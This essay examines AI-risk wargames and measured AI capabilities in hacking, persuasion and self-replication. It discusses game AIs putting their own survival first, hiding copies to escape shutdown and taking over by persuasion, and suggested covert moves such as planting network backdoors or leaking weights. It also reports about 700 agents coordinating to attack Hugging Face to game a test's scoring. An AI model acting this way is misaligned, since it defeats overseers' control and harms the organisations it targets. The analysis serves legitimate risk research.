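In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a game in which about a dozen people played characters such as the US president, his chief of staff and the whole AI safety community. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the game. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI grew more capable. The game borrows its pace from the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their own successors, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027.

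Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The AI turned out not to be evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity. The organisers leave the AI's values to chance because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended.

These dice can affect the result as much as a capability card. Suppose an AI with hostile values takes over in three-quarters of games and one with friendly values never does. Lowering the chance of rolling hostile values from two-thirds to one-third then cuts AI takeovers from half of all games to a quarter, even though the AI's abilities and everyone's play stay the same.

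Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. The timetable expands what the AI can do but can't improve its player's ideas. This matters little in the first round, when the AI may be about as clever as the person playing it. By the last round, the AI has superhuman abilities but is still following a human's plan, so the early rounds are better evidence of what an AI might choose to do.

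The timetable also limits how long the human players have to respond. One version of the exercise starts about nine months before superintelligence. If a round stands for three months, the players have three rounds, or an hour and a half of real time, to negotiate and enforce a treaty. If the timetable ran at half the pace, they would have six rounds. Anyone who finds the AI 2027 timetable too fast has reason to be wary of results in which the humans ran out of time.

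The exercise and the scenario are not independent. According to *AI 2027*, about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people informed the scenario. Its writers were not aiming for a particular ending, and players can reach other endings in the exercise. Still, a game that ends as the scenario predicts is weak confirmation, because earlier games helped shape the scenario and the scenario now sets the pace of the games.

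### Two games with opposite winners

One participant has reported on two AI Futures games with different premises. In "Plan A", the US government was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the participant expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent government. It considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

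The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If talks fail in Plan A, it can go on to win the AI race at some risk of an AI takeover, so China gladly accepts almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In Optimal China, the Chinese government had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't care about the risk. Even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't back its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

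This explanation doesn't depend on any particular AI power, but the pause does affect those powers because it stops the AI from moving up the timetable. The humans in Plan A won by preventing a superhuman AI from appearing, so their victory doesn't show that they could have beaten one.

The premise strongly influenced the outcome of both games because it determined which government wanted a pause and how much leverage that government had. The players still had to make the deal in Plan A, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively in Optimal China. Two games are also too few to show that the winner changed because a different government wanted the pause. The AI player draws new goals each game, and in Optimal China the AI was strongly power-seeking, within some ethical limits. An AI with different goals might have left the same humans in charge.

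Some of those limits came from a real document. One of the AIs' goals was to follow their specification, the developer's written rules for their behaviour, and the players used OpenAI's current one as a reference. To the extent that the AIs wanted to follow it, they put principles such as human rights first and then obeyed the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever operates the model. So during a power struggle at an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. AIs with different prompts also came into conflict with one another, although one participant played them all. These events followed from a rule about obedience and a dispute between people, and required no superhuman ability.

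Assumptions about computing power helped the AI more. The AIs running in OpenAI's data centres made up about 20% of all AIs at first and slightly more than 50% at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. An AI could thus gain half the world's AI workforce by winning over one company, while publicly available AIs had little effect on the outcome.

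In the same game, missile strikes destroyed much of the world's computing stock, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important without anyone having to grant it. If one month's output equals 3% of the existing stock and the strikes destroy 70% of that stock, a month's output then equals 10% of what remains. Players can discover such effects even when the AI's abilities are entirely assumed.

### Takeover by persuasion

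The participant in the two games also concluded that an AI can effectively take over by persuasion early on, when it is very good at it but not yet superhuman. Past a certain level of capability, everyone who matters needs AI advisers to keep up with their rivals, and the AIs use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. They can also influence the people who write the specification, so an AI that faithfully obeys its rules could become dangerous as the humans it advises rewrite those rules to reflect its values.

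The participant doubted that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the exercises. But a president's AI adviser also gains influence from daily access to the president, which follows from the premise that leaders cannot compete without AI advice. An adviser whom both sides of a dispute consult may achieve a lot even if it is only moderately persuasive. Someone who rejects the result would therefore also need to explain why leaders would refuse or ignore such advice.

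It is also unclear how the persuasion took effect. The facilitator may have ruled that officials agreed, which would make it a granted power, or the AI player may have actually convinced the other participants, which would make it a demonstrated one. Someone playing a president who relies on AI advice may also follow it to play the role well, without finding it convincing. In that case, the advice works because of what the player believes about presidents, and the AI player's skill hardly matters.

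A facilitator could distinguish these cases by asking each human player after every round why they followed the AI's advice. The answers would provide some evidence about persuasion if players changed their minds despite knowing that the AI might have hidden goals, but not if they were following a ruling. Even then, the stakes in a game are low, and a real adviser would have more than half an hour to persuade someone.

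### A shutdown that came too late

In a game in Washington based on AI 2027, with well-known AI thinkers and former officials among the players, the AI misbehaved so conspicuously that nobody could miss the warning. The players agreed to an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers around the world. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost.

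The defeat was the players' judgement about what would happen next, which they did not play out. They thought the surviving AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and expand its power by manipulating people, hacking or using some method they would never think of. The last possibility is an effect card in its broadest form, which the group granted by consensus after the game.

They may have been right, but the argument is weakest on computing power. An AI confined to a few machines might run slowly or only in part, and the shutdown had removed the data centres it would need to grow. Players of The Treacherous Turn track computing power with compute points. If the Washington group had counted the AI's remaining servers in a similar way, they could have asked how long it would need to recover and whether anyone might find it first.

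The time a shutdown takes deserves as much attention as the AI's cunning. Suppose an AI facing a shutdown has a 30% chance per month of getting a copy out unnoticed. The chance that a copy escapes is then about 66% if the shutdown takes three months, and about 8% if it takes a week. When each round represents a few months, a shutdown that takes one round also takes a few months. A facilitator can avoid this by splitting the round, so that players find out whether their governments could have acted within days.

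One of the players later noted that the shutdown had also switched off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Whether those systems would have helped depends on whether they were trustworthy and whether their operators would have let them act fast enough. A game could test the decision to shut everything down by letting the human teams keep a few AIs running, provided dice rolls also determined those AIs' values.

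### Moves that nobody made

A reader's objection to AI 2027 bears directly on how much AI players can imagine. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company contains its misaligned system, Agent-4, and the reader asked why Agent-4 had not prepared for this. It could have planted a hidden way out of the company's network, or let a competitor steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in what looked like an ordinary theft. It could also have influenced the debate about its future, for instance by leaking damaging information about employees who wanted to slow down.

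One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection so far. The author replied that none of these moves had happened in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The author added that a real system might hold back because the first two moves might be riskier for Agent-4 than political influence, and because a system that excels at AI research could be worse at corporate politics.

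If AI players chose a move in one game out of ten, the chance of not seeing it in 25 games would be only 7.2%. So if the author's remark covers all the exercises behind the scenario, players rarely choose these moves. But this is evidence about the players, who may not have thought of the moves, may have thought them too risky, or may have been too busy with the other participants. Only a conversation with the AI player after the game could show which explanation is right.

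A reader proposed all three moves in a comment, so thinking of them doesn't require a superhuman mind. The exercises may therefore have understated what an AI would try, while the facilitator's rulings overstated how easily it would succeed. The organisers could fairly easily collect such suggestions from readers and give them to the next AI player, who would still decide whether to use them.

### A version for animal advocates

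Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement played an adaptation of the AI Futures exercise in Warsaw in September 2025. The game ran for four rounds over three hours, with roles for governments, AI companies, farming businesses, campaigners, funders and the media. After the second round, the organisers announced that American companies had developed AGI.

This announcement changed the game without an AI doing anything. Campaigners had organised a strike of vegan employees at an AI company over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike briefly worked. Once AGI existed, the strikers lost their bargaining power because the company could replace them, and the US government ordered it to fire them.

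Both versions of the organisers' animal welfare scenario ended in escalation between the United States and China. No participant was playing a scheming AI, so such a player cannot have caused the escalation. It may reflect how people expect these governments to behave, or the influence of the format's roles and starting conditions. A great-power crisis at the end of an AI Futures game is therefore not enough to show that the AI player caused it.

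### Intelligence Rising and its technology tree

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes over 30 early events in the development of Intelligence Rising. It lists many kinds of role, including soldiers, diplomats, companies and campaigners, but no AI system. In the first version, players chose their own actions, and the outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", a personal understanding of how AI and politics work. The facilitator sometimes also used random numbers.

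In one such game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By the end of the game, in 2035, unemployment stood at 17.1%, most people were content thanks to social services such as a universal basic income, and sources who confirmed that AGI existed put the probability that it was safe at anywhere from 25% to 75%. The facilitator had determined both the technological progress and the effects of the players' actions, so even the unemployment figure was a judgment rather than the output of an economic model.

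According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a description by the Cambridge research centre where the game originated, the developers later codified more of the game, including the players' powers and resources, research options and how actions succeed or fail. Sessions became more consistent, and facilitators needed less expertise.

Avin and colleagues describe a structured version for eight players, who lead the American and Chinese governments and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. New AI technologies are arranged in a technology tree, where progress on earlier technologies unlocks later ones. Each technology allows certain products and capabilities, and cards list their requirements and effects on the game. Every turn, an organisation divides a limited supply of AI "talent" among its projects and rolls one die for each unit of talent. Under one set of instructions, a 5 or 6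 is a success. A project that needs only one success then has a 33.3% chance with one unit of talent and a 70.4% chance with three.

The teams thus have to earn their AI capabilities instead of receiving them automatically, as they would under the AI Futures timetable. In one reported game, an experienced player leading China put large resources into secret moves from the start. The rolls failed in the first two rounds, but the player kept going, and the investment brought recurring benefits that gave China a powerful cyber advantage. The designers decided what such an advantage was worth, but pursuing it was the player's choice.

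Avin and colleagues found that the number of options could overwhelm players as capabilities multiplied. The AI player in an AI Futures game may have the same problem, since the character's abilities grow every half hour.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The recurring themes are the destabilising effect of AI races, international agreements that form and then come under strain, the importance of cybersecurity, and crises that suddenly change the course of events. These themes describe how people behave when AI is both valuable and dangerous. A dice roll determines whether the most advanced AI is safe, which leaves out the possibility that an unsafe AI might conceal itself, make promises or wait for a better moment. The games can therefore show whether competing teams will accept a risk of disaster, but the designers and the facilitator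 decide how large that risk is and what a hostile AI would do with its freedom.

There is some evidence that role-play predicts human decisions. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which people forecast conflicts badly when they only imagined themselves in someone else's position, but much better when they acted out the conflict with others. This supports having people play presidents and chief executives, but offers little support for having a human play a superhuman AI, because no such AI has existed whose real decisions could be compared with the player's.

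Another of their rules might still help an AI player. They encouraged participants to be realistic but not too conservative, so that about one action in ten would be something the participant thought only 10% likely. An AI player that takes six actions in a game would average fewer than one such move, so a facilitator who wants to see unusual strategies might ask for more.

### Robot Insurgency and its scripted attack

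RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise has no AI player either, and its script settles everything the AI does in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, which RAND began in spring 2025. Participants act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each run takes two hours.

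In the first of two turns, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the officials learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

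The participants discuss what to recommend, but RAND wrote both turns in advance, so nothing they decide in the first can stop the AI from spreading in the second. RAND also tells them to assume that the world's vulnerabilities are much the same as today's, so the scenario has a much more capable attacker without any matching improvement in defense.

Many participants said that an effective response to a rogue AI agent might be nearly impossible given how far the agents had spread in the scenario, though this mostly restates the scenario's premise. In one run, participants reasoned that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another secure way to communicate. They had extended the AI's powers much as an umpire might when reading a loosely worded capability card.

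Other findings depend less on the AI's strength. Participants who suspected China of the attack wanted an assertive response to deter it from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both, so participants needed to know who had attacked. This dilemma would arise even with a much weaker AI, provided its attack looked like something a state might do. The runs cannot show how likely such confusion is, because the script withheld the attacker's identity.

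The participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. They didn't know which systems to unplug first or whether the government could shut down some without shutting down all. In every run, they wanted to counterattack the AI, with ideas ranging from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Nobody ruled on whether any of this would work, so the exercise shows what people would want to do but not whether it would succeed. The same is true of the nuclear crisis game that Schneider and colleagues ran.

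Participants asked for a better understanding of a rogue AI's psychology so that they could communicate with it, but the scripted agents were silent. An AI player could have answered them, made an offer or used the talks to gain time. Without that ability, the AI is weaker in one respect than its spread across the world would suggest, and the crisis looks more like a natural disaster than a conflict with an adversary.

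Fifty people took part in the four runs, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 analysts. Eleven of the 12 people in the third group were analysts, most of them junior, and everyone in the fourth was an official. All four groups wanted cooperation with China against a rogue AI and a way to shut down particular systems, so one profession's habits are less likely to explain these requests. But all four worked from nearly the same script, so their agreement is weak evidence of what players would want in a different crisis.

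Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with changes, which might include letting participants identify the attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these runs with the first four could show which capabilities change the officials' decisions. A version in which the agents had reached only one country would also show how much of the participants' pessimism came from the scale of the scripted attack.

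### Who plays and what gets reported

The players in these games are not typical of the people who would handle a real crisis. RAND invited officials and analysts partly for their work on AI, and people who spend an afternoon on an AI Futures exercise are likely to take the danger from AI seriously already. This bias matters most when the group judges what is plausible, as it did at the end of the Washington game.

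The participant who reported the two games with opposite winners followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear in a meeting but not reveal who said it, and so would not say which role they had played or with whom. The missing role matters because players could honestly disagree about what decided a game. An AI player might think persuasion won it, while a president might think the facilitator simply announced the win.

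People may also be more inclined to write about losing to the AI than about beating it. If the AI wins 40% of games, and participants publish accounts of half of its wins but a fifth of the humans', then the AI wins 62.5% of the published games. Readers cannot correct for this with so few runs and no comparison group. The organisers could, by publishing the number of games they ran and the winner of each, without naming any players.

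Even a complete list of winners would leave out the facilitator's rulings. An account of a game may include the fact that a copy of the AI escaped or that a government followed the AI's advice, but not what the AI player proposed, what odds the facilitator gave the proposal, or whether anyone objected. If the organisers also published the umpire's log, readers could reject one ruling and still learn from the rest of the game.

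## How granted hacking, persuasion and self-replication compare with measured AI abilities

If an umpire's log shows that the AI player had a 60% chance of breaking into a network, a reader needs something to compare that number with. Tests of real AI systems now give rough figures for hacking, persuasion and self-replication, but each figure holds only under certain conditions. A card that gives an accurate figure without its conditions can still badly misstate what an AI can do.

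### Hacking an undefended network

A designer who writes "Hacking: gain access to any computer system" assumes that the AI system can break into every target, however little time it has. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has measured a narrower ability using a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Capturing the whole network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

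Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

A 3 in 10 chance is close to the chance of rolling 9 or more on two six-sided dice (27.8%), and 6 in 10 is close to the chance of rolling 7 or more (58.3%). A designer who set the odds from the April result would have had to change them a month later. With only ten attempts per result, however, the difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for April and 26% to 88% for May. But the newer version also captured a second network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

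The model also made progress in its failed attempts. In April, it completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. An umpire who treats a failed roll as if nothing had happened understates what such an attack would achieve. It would be more accurate to let the AI player keep part of the network, or to let the human players find traces of the intrusion.

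AISI had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building and securing a tougher simulated network, Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no weaknesses planted for a model to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models captured the network in every run they completed, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never captured it.

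Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The effect of these figures on a card depends on how much time a turn represents. If a turn lasts three months, 15 hours is a small part of it, and an AI system could make many attempts. Limiting the AI player to one attempt per turn would then need some other justification, such as the risk of discovery. In a game about a single weekend, the break-in could take a third of the available time.

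The test had important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and it lacked the cloud services that most organisations use. A mistake in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre that the results don't show that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

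AISI, however, called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Both statements can be true, because the models might do better on this network with a larger budget or human help and still do worse on a network with people watching it.

For a card designer, the most serious gap in AISI's tests is that they include no defenders. In the four-step contract plan, a strict detection rule restrained the AI player more than a smaller bonus did. The tests give a reasonable basis for setting the bonus but almost none for setting the detection rule.

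Being able to attack also doesn't mean that an attack will happen. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities* reports a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a better reason not to use high test scores to forecast how often attacks will occur than it is evidence of what the model could do if someone directed it to attack without safeguards.

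### Hundreds of agents at once

AISI's tests measure how well a model attacks a network its testers chose. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test, each isolated from the others. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident.

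Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scoring worked.

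Most wargames give the AI role to one person who takes one action per turn, which is a poor model of 700 agents working together. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others divided theirs up and passed the parts on. Some agents risked spoiling their own chances by running experiments to get information for the group. Given this evidence, a designer could reasonably grant an AI player several actions per turn or put a whole team in the role.

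The same incident also shows that an AI's copies can share a false belief, a weakness that a card should include. The agents believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their effort into getting around that check, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set it up. When 700 agents share a false belief, they are not making 700 independent attempts, just as retries help little when every attempt depends on one software flaw. An umpire could therefore let the human players mislead the AI player and have all its copies act on the mistake.

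The investigators warn that their data missed some of the activity and that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts. The rough numbers are more trustworthy than any explanation of why particular agents joined in.

### Persuading strangers

A persuasion card like the one in the data centre example guarantees an official's agreement once per turn. The best evidence on real systems comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people.

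In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

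Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. This result is closer to a measure of decisions than a shift in average opinion is.

A roll of 9 or more on two dice (27.8%) roughly matches the human persuaders' success rate. A +1 bonus would raise the chance to 41.7% and a +2 bonus to 58.3%, so the AI's measured advantage falls between the two. A card that guarantees agreement gives the AI a much larger advantage than the one measured.

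A moderate advantage in persuasion grows when a plan needs several people to agree. If the AI player must persuade three officials independently and has a 48% chance with each, it has an 11.1% chance of persuading all three. A human persuader with a 30% chance each time has a 2.7% chance. The AI is about four times as likely as the human to persuade all three, though only 1.6 times as likely to persuade a single official.

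The AI models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. A card based on this evidence should therefore apply only to written exchanges with someone who reads long replies. Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested whether the models keep their advantage in spoken meetings.

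The AI models seem to have persuaded people by making many factual claims. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. But in a ministry, an official's staff might check a memo before anyone acts on it, so the umpire could give the human players a chance to discover a false claim each time the AI uses its persuasion card.

### From a £1 donation to a head of state

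In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each person a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

This is good evidence that AI can change both behaviour and stated opinions. It is much weaker evidence for a card that lets an AI player win over a head of state. The participants had volunteered to chat with a stranger for pay and could lose at most £1. A president has advisers who will object, voters and allies to answer to, and usually a longer history with the issue. Even in the study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic.

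The AI also has to reach the president, because a persuasive message has no effect if an aide deletes it first. A designer should grant that access separately.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The evidence is therefore stronger for a card that secures one decision on the same day than for one that turns an official into a permanent ally.

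The comparison could also understate what an AI adviser might do. The experiments tested single conversations between strangers, whereas a president might consult the same AI every day for years and come to trust it. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would have a larger effect. The participant who reported on two AI Futures games doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games, but these experiments can't show whether that doubt is right about a trusted adviser.

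### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky tested persuasion differently in his AI-box games, which began in 2002. He played an AI confined to a sealed computer, and another person played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none. Yudkowsky had no card to overrule a refusal, so he had to persuade the gatekeeper himself.

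The first two gatekeepers had said that no argument could make them release the AI, but both released it. Yudkowsky later played three more games for larger sums and won one. Three wins in five games is a striking result for a human, since a gatekeeper could win by saying no until time ran out.

The results are hard to generalise from. Yudkowsky has kept the conversations private, so outsiders can't judge whether his arguments would work on other people. The gatekeepers had chosen to play and knew that no real AI would escape. The rules also granted him the small power to supply the result of any imaginary safety test that the gatekeeper ran on the AI.

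Still, the games test whether persuasion can overcome a commitment to refuse, which Hackenburg and colleagues did not test. They also show that a person playing a superhuman AI can sometimes win without a persuasion card. An organiser who wants some of that realism could let the AI player argue in person and use a card only to make up for the player's limited skill.

For example, the participant playing the official could rate their willingness to sign from 0 to 100 after the conversation, and sign at 50 or above. The AI models in the experiments beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, so the umpire might add 8 to the rating. An official at 45 would then sign, but one at 20 would not. The participant still makes most of the decision, and the size of the grant is based on the experiments.

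### Copying itself

A card that reads "Copy yourself to any server" combines several abilities. The AI system has to obtain its own weights, find computers powerful enough to run them, install a working copy and keep it running. AISI's *RepliBench* introduces tests for these abilities and defines autonomous replication as an AI's ability to create copies of itself that can replicate across the internet.

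In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests are simplified versions of single tasks, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the tasks in sequence without anyone noticing. It had also seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

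If an escape needs four stages and each succeeds 60% of the time, the chance of completing all four is 13.0%, so a designer who uses that 60% as the chance of escape overstates it. The true chance in 2025 was probably even lower, because models did worse at the later stages, installing a copy and keeping access to the computer.

A newer experiment, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), combined the stages by asking models to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%.

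However, the Claude models installed Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, rather than copying themselves, because they had no access to their own weights. A smaller version of Qwen did copy itself, in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, it spread through three more machines, ending on a third continent, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction.

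The researchers built each target server with one fairly easy weakness and no other defences, and they told the models where to find it. The servers also had the expensive processors that such models need. Air and colleagues think finding suitable, vulnerable servers is probably the main obstacle to replication on the open internet. A self-copying card should therefore specify how many such servers exist in the game, because allowing copying to "any server" removes that obstacle.

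Whether the copies multiply depends on how many attempts each one can make before somebody shuts it down. With a 33% chance per attempt, a copy that gets two attempts produces 0.67 new copies on average, so the population shrinks. With four attempts it produces 1.33, and the population tends to grow. The human players could therefore stop the spread by finding copies sooner, even if they never find them all. The experiment gives the chance per attempt but not the number of attempts a copy would get, because nobody was trying to stop the models.

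A model's size also limits where it can copy itself. Even the larger Qwen model, at about 119 gigabytes, needs two high-end processors, and the most advanced models may need much more. A card could let the AI player choose between a full copy on a rare, powerful server and a weaker copy on more common machines.

An AI that can't access its own weights might try to train a replacement instead. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can reproduce by training a new model on their own output. For a large model, this remains technically and economically infeasible, so a wargame designer who wants an AI to escape this way has to assume a future breakthrough.

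### A calibrated hacking card

The card that reads "Hacking: gain access to any computer system" can now be much more specific. The version below is for a character about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

| | Calibrated card |
|---|---|
| Power | Break into one organisation's internal network and gain an administrator's rights on part of it |
| Success rate | 4 or more on two dice (91.7%) for each attempt |
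| Conditions | The AI has a connection to the network, its safeguards against cyberattacks are off, no security staff are on watch, and the organisation runs its own servers |
| Time and cost | About 15 hours and $170 of computing per attempt |
| With security staff on watch | 7 or more (58.3%), and a total of 4 or less exposes the attack. This line is an assumption. |
| Not included | Getting the connection, changing records unnoticed, or controlling machinery |
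| Source | AISI's Zero Energy test, December 2026, with 12 successes in 12 attempts |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if a new test result appears |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are too few to justify a 100% success rate. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, giving 13 out of 14, or 92.9%. The closest match on two dice is a roll of 4 or more. The true rate on that network could still be as low as 74%, so a cautious designer might require 5 or more (83.3%).

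The review date is close because the results change quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend. AISI also wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would capture Zero Energy. A card should not stay in a deck for years, because even experts who test these systems can be wrong about the next few months.

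In the contract plan, the new card covers the break-in and the administrator's rights. The AI player must still roll 7 or more to reach the internal network, and again to alter the bids. The whole plan succeeds 31.2% of the time. With the vague card, it succeeded 19.8% or 58.3% of the time, depending on how many steps the umpire thought "hacking" covered.

If security staff are on watch, the chance falls to 19.8%, or to 5.7% if the designer requires 10 or more for the break-in. No measurement supports choosing one number over the other. When the line is marked as an assumption, players and analysts know where to direct their objections.

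The human players may need a capability card too. AISI notes that cyber defenders have also made significant advances with recent models, which can find weaknesses before an attacker does. If the umpire updates the attacker's odds every three months but leaves the ministry's defences as they were in 2025, the game will gradually become unfair to the defenders.

### Where the measurements stop

A perfect score shows that a model can pass the test, but not how much more it could do. GPT-6.2 Astra might have barely managed Zero Energy, or it might be able to capture far better-protected networks. AISI had the same problem in May with its shorter hacking tasks, because the newest models completed nearly all of the longest ones, which take a human expert up to 12 hours.

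Designers can extrapolate from the trend. If an AI system can reliably complete 12-hour tasks and that length doubles every 4.7 months, it would reach a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, in roughly 18 months. With AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it would take two and a half years. But designers can't extrapolate to tasks that no human could do, because the scale measures AI ability by how long a human expert would take.

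Persuasion has a different limit, because some people may refuse whatever anyone says to them, as two of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did. An AI that converts 48% of opponents might improve to 60% or 70%, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the figure must approach 100%. A designer who gives a superhuman AI guaranteed persuasion is assuming that everyone can be persuaded, as well as that the AI is skilled enough to do it.

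The Zero Energy result offers some support for effect cards. AISI's specialists had tried to secure the network and had not deliberately left a way in, but two models found one, partly through original experiments of a kind AISI had not seen in earlier tests. A wargame designer could have allowed for this attack by granting access to the network, but not by listing only the methods those specialists expected.

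Part of that surprise came from AISI's mistake in setting up the network. A flaw in a test can make an AI look more capable than it is, much as the naval officer's trick in NAVTAG exploited the program rather than an enemy. Real networks contain mistakes too, so the models' success is still some evidence of their ability, but it does not clearly show that they could defeat a network set up as its owners intended.

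For a superhuman character, a designer can treat the measured success rates as a minimum. An AI more capable than GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking should do at least as well against an undefended network under the same conditions, so a lower rate would need an explanation. Anything above that minimum, including success against alert defenders, belongs on a separate line of the card with the designer's reasons.
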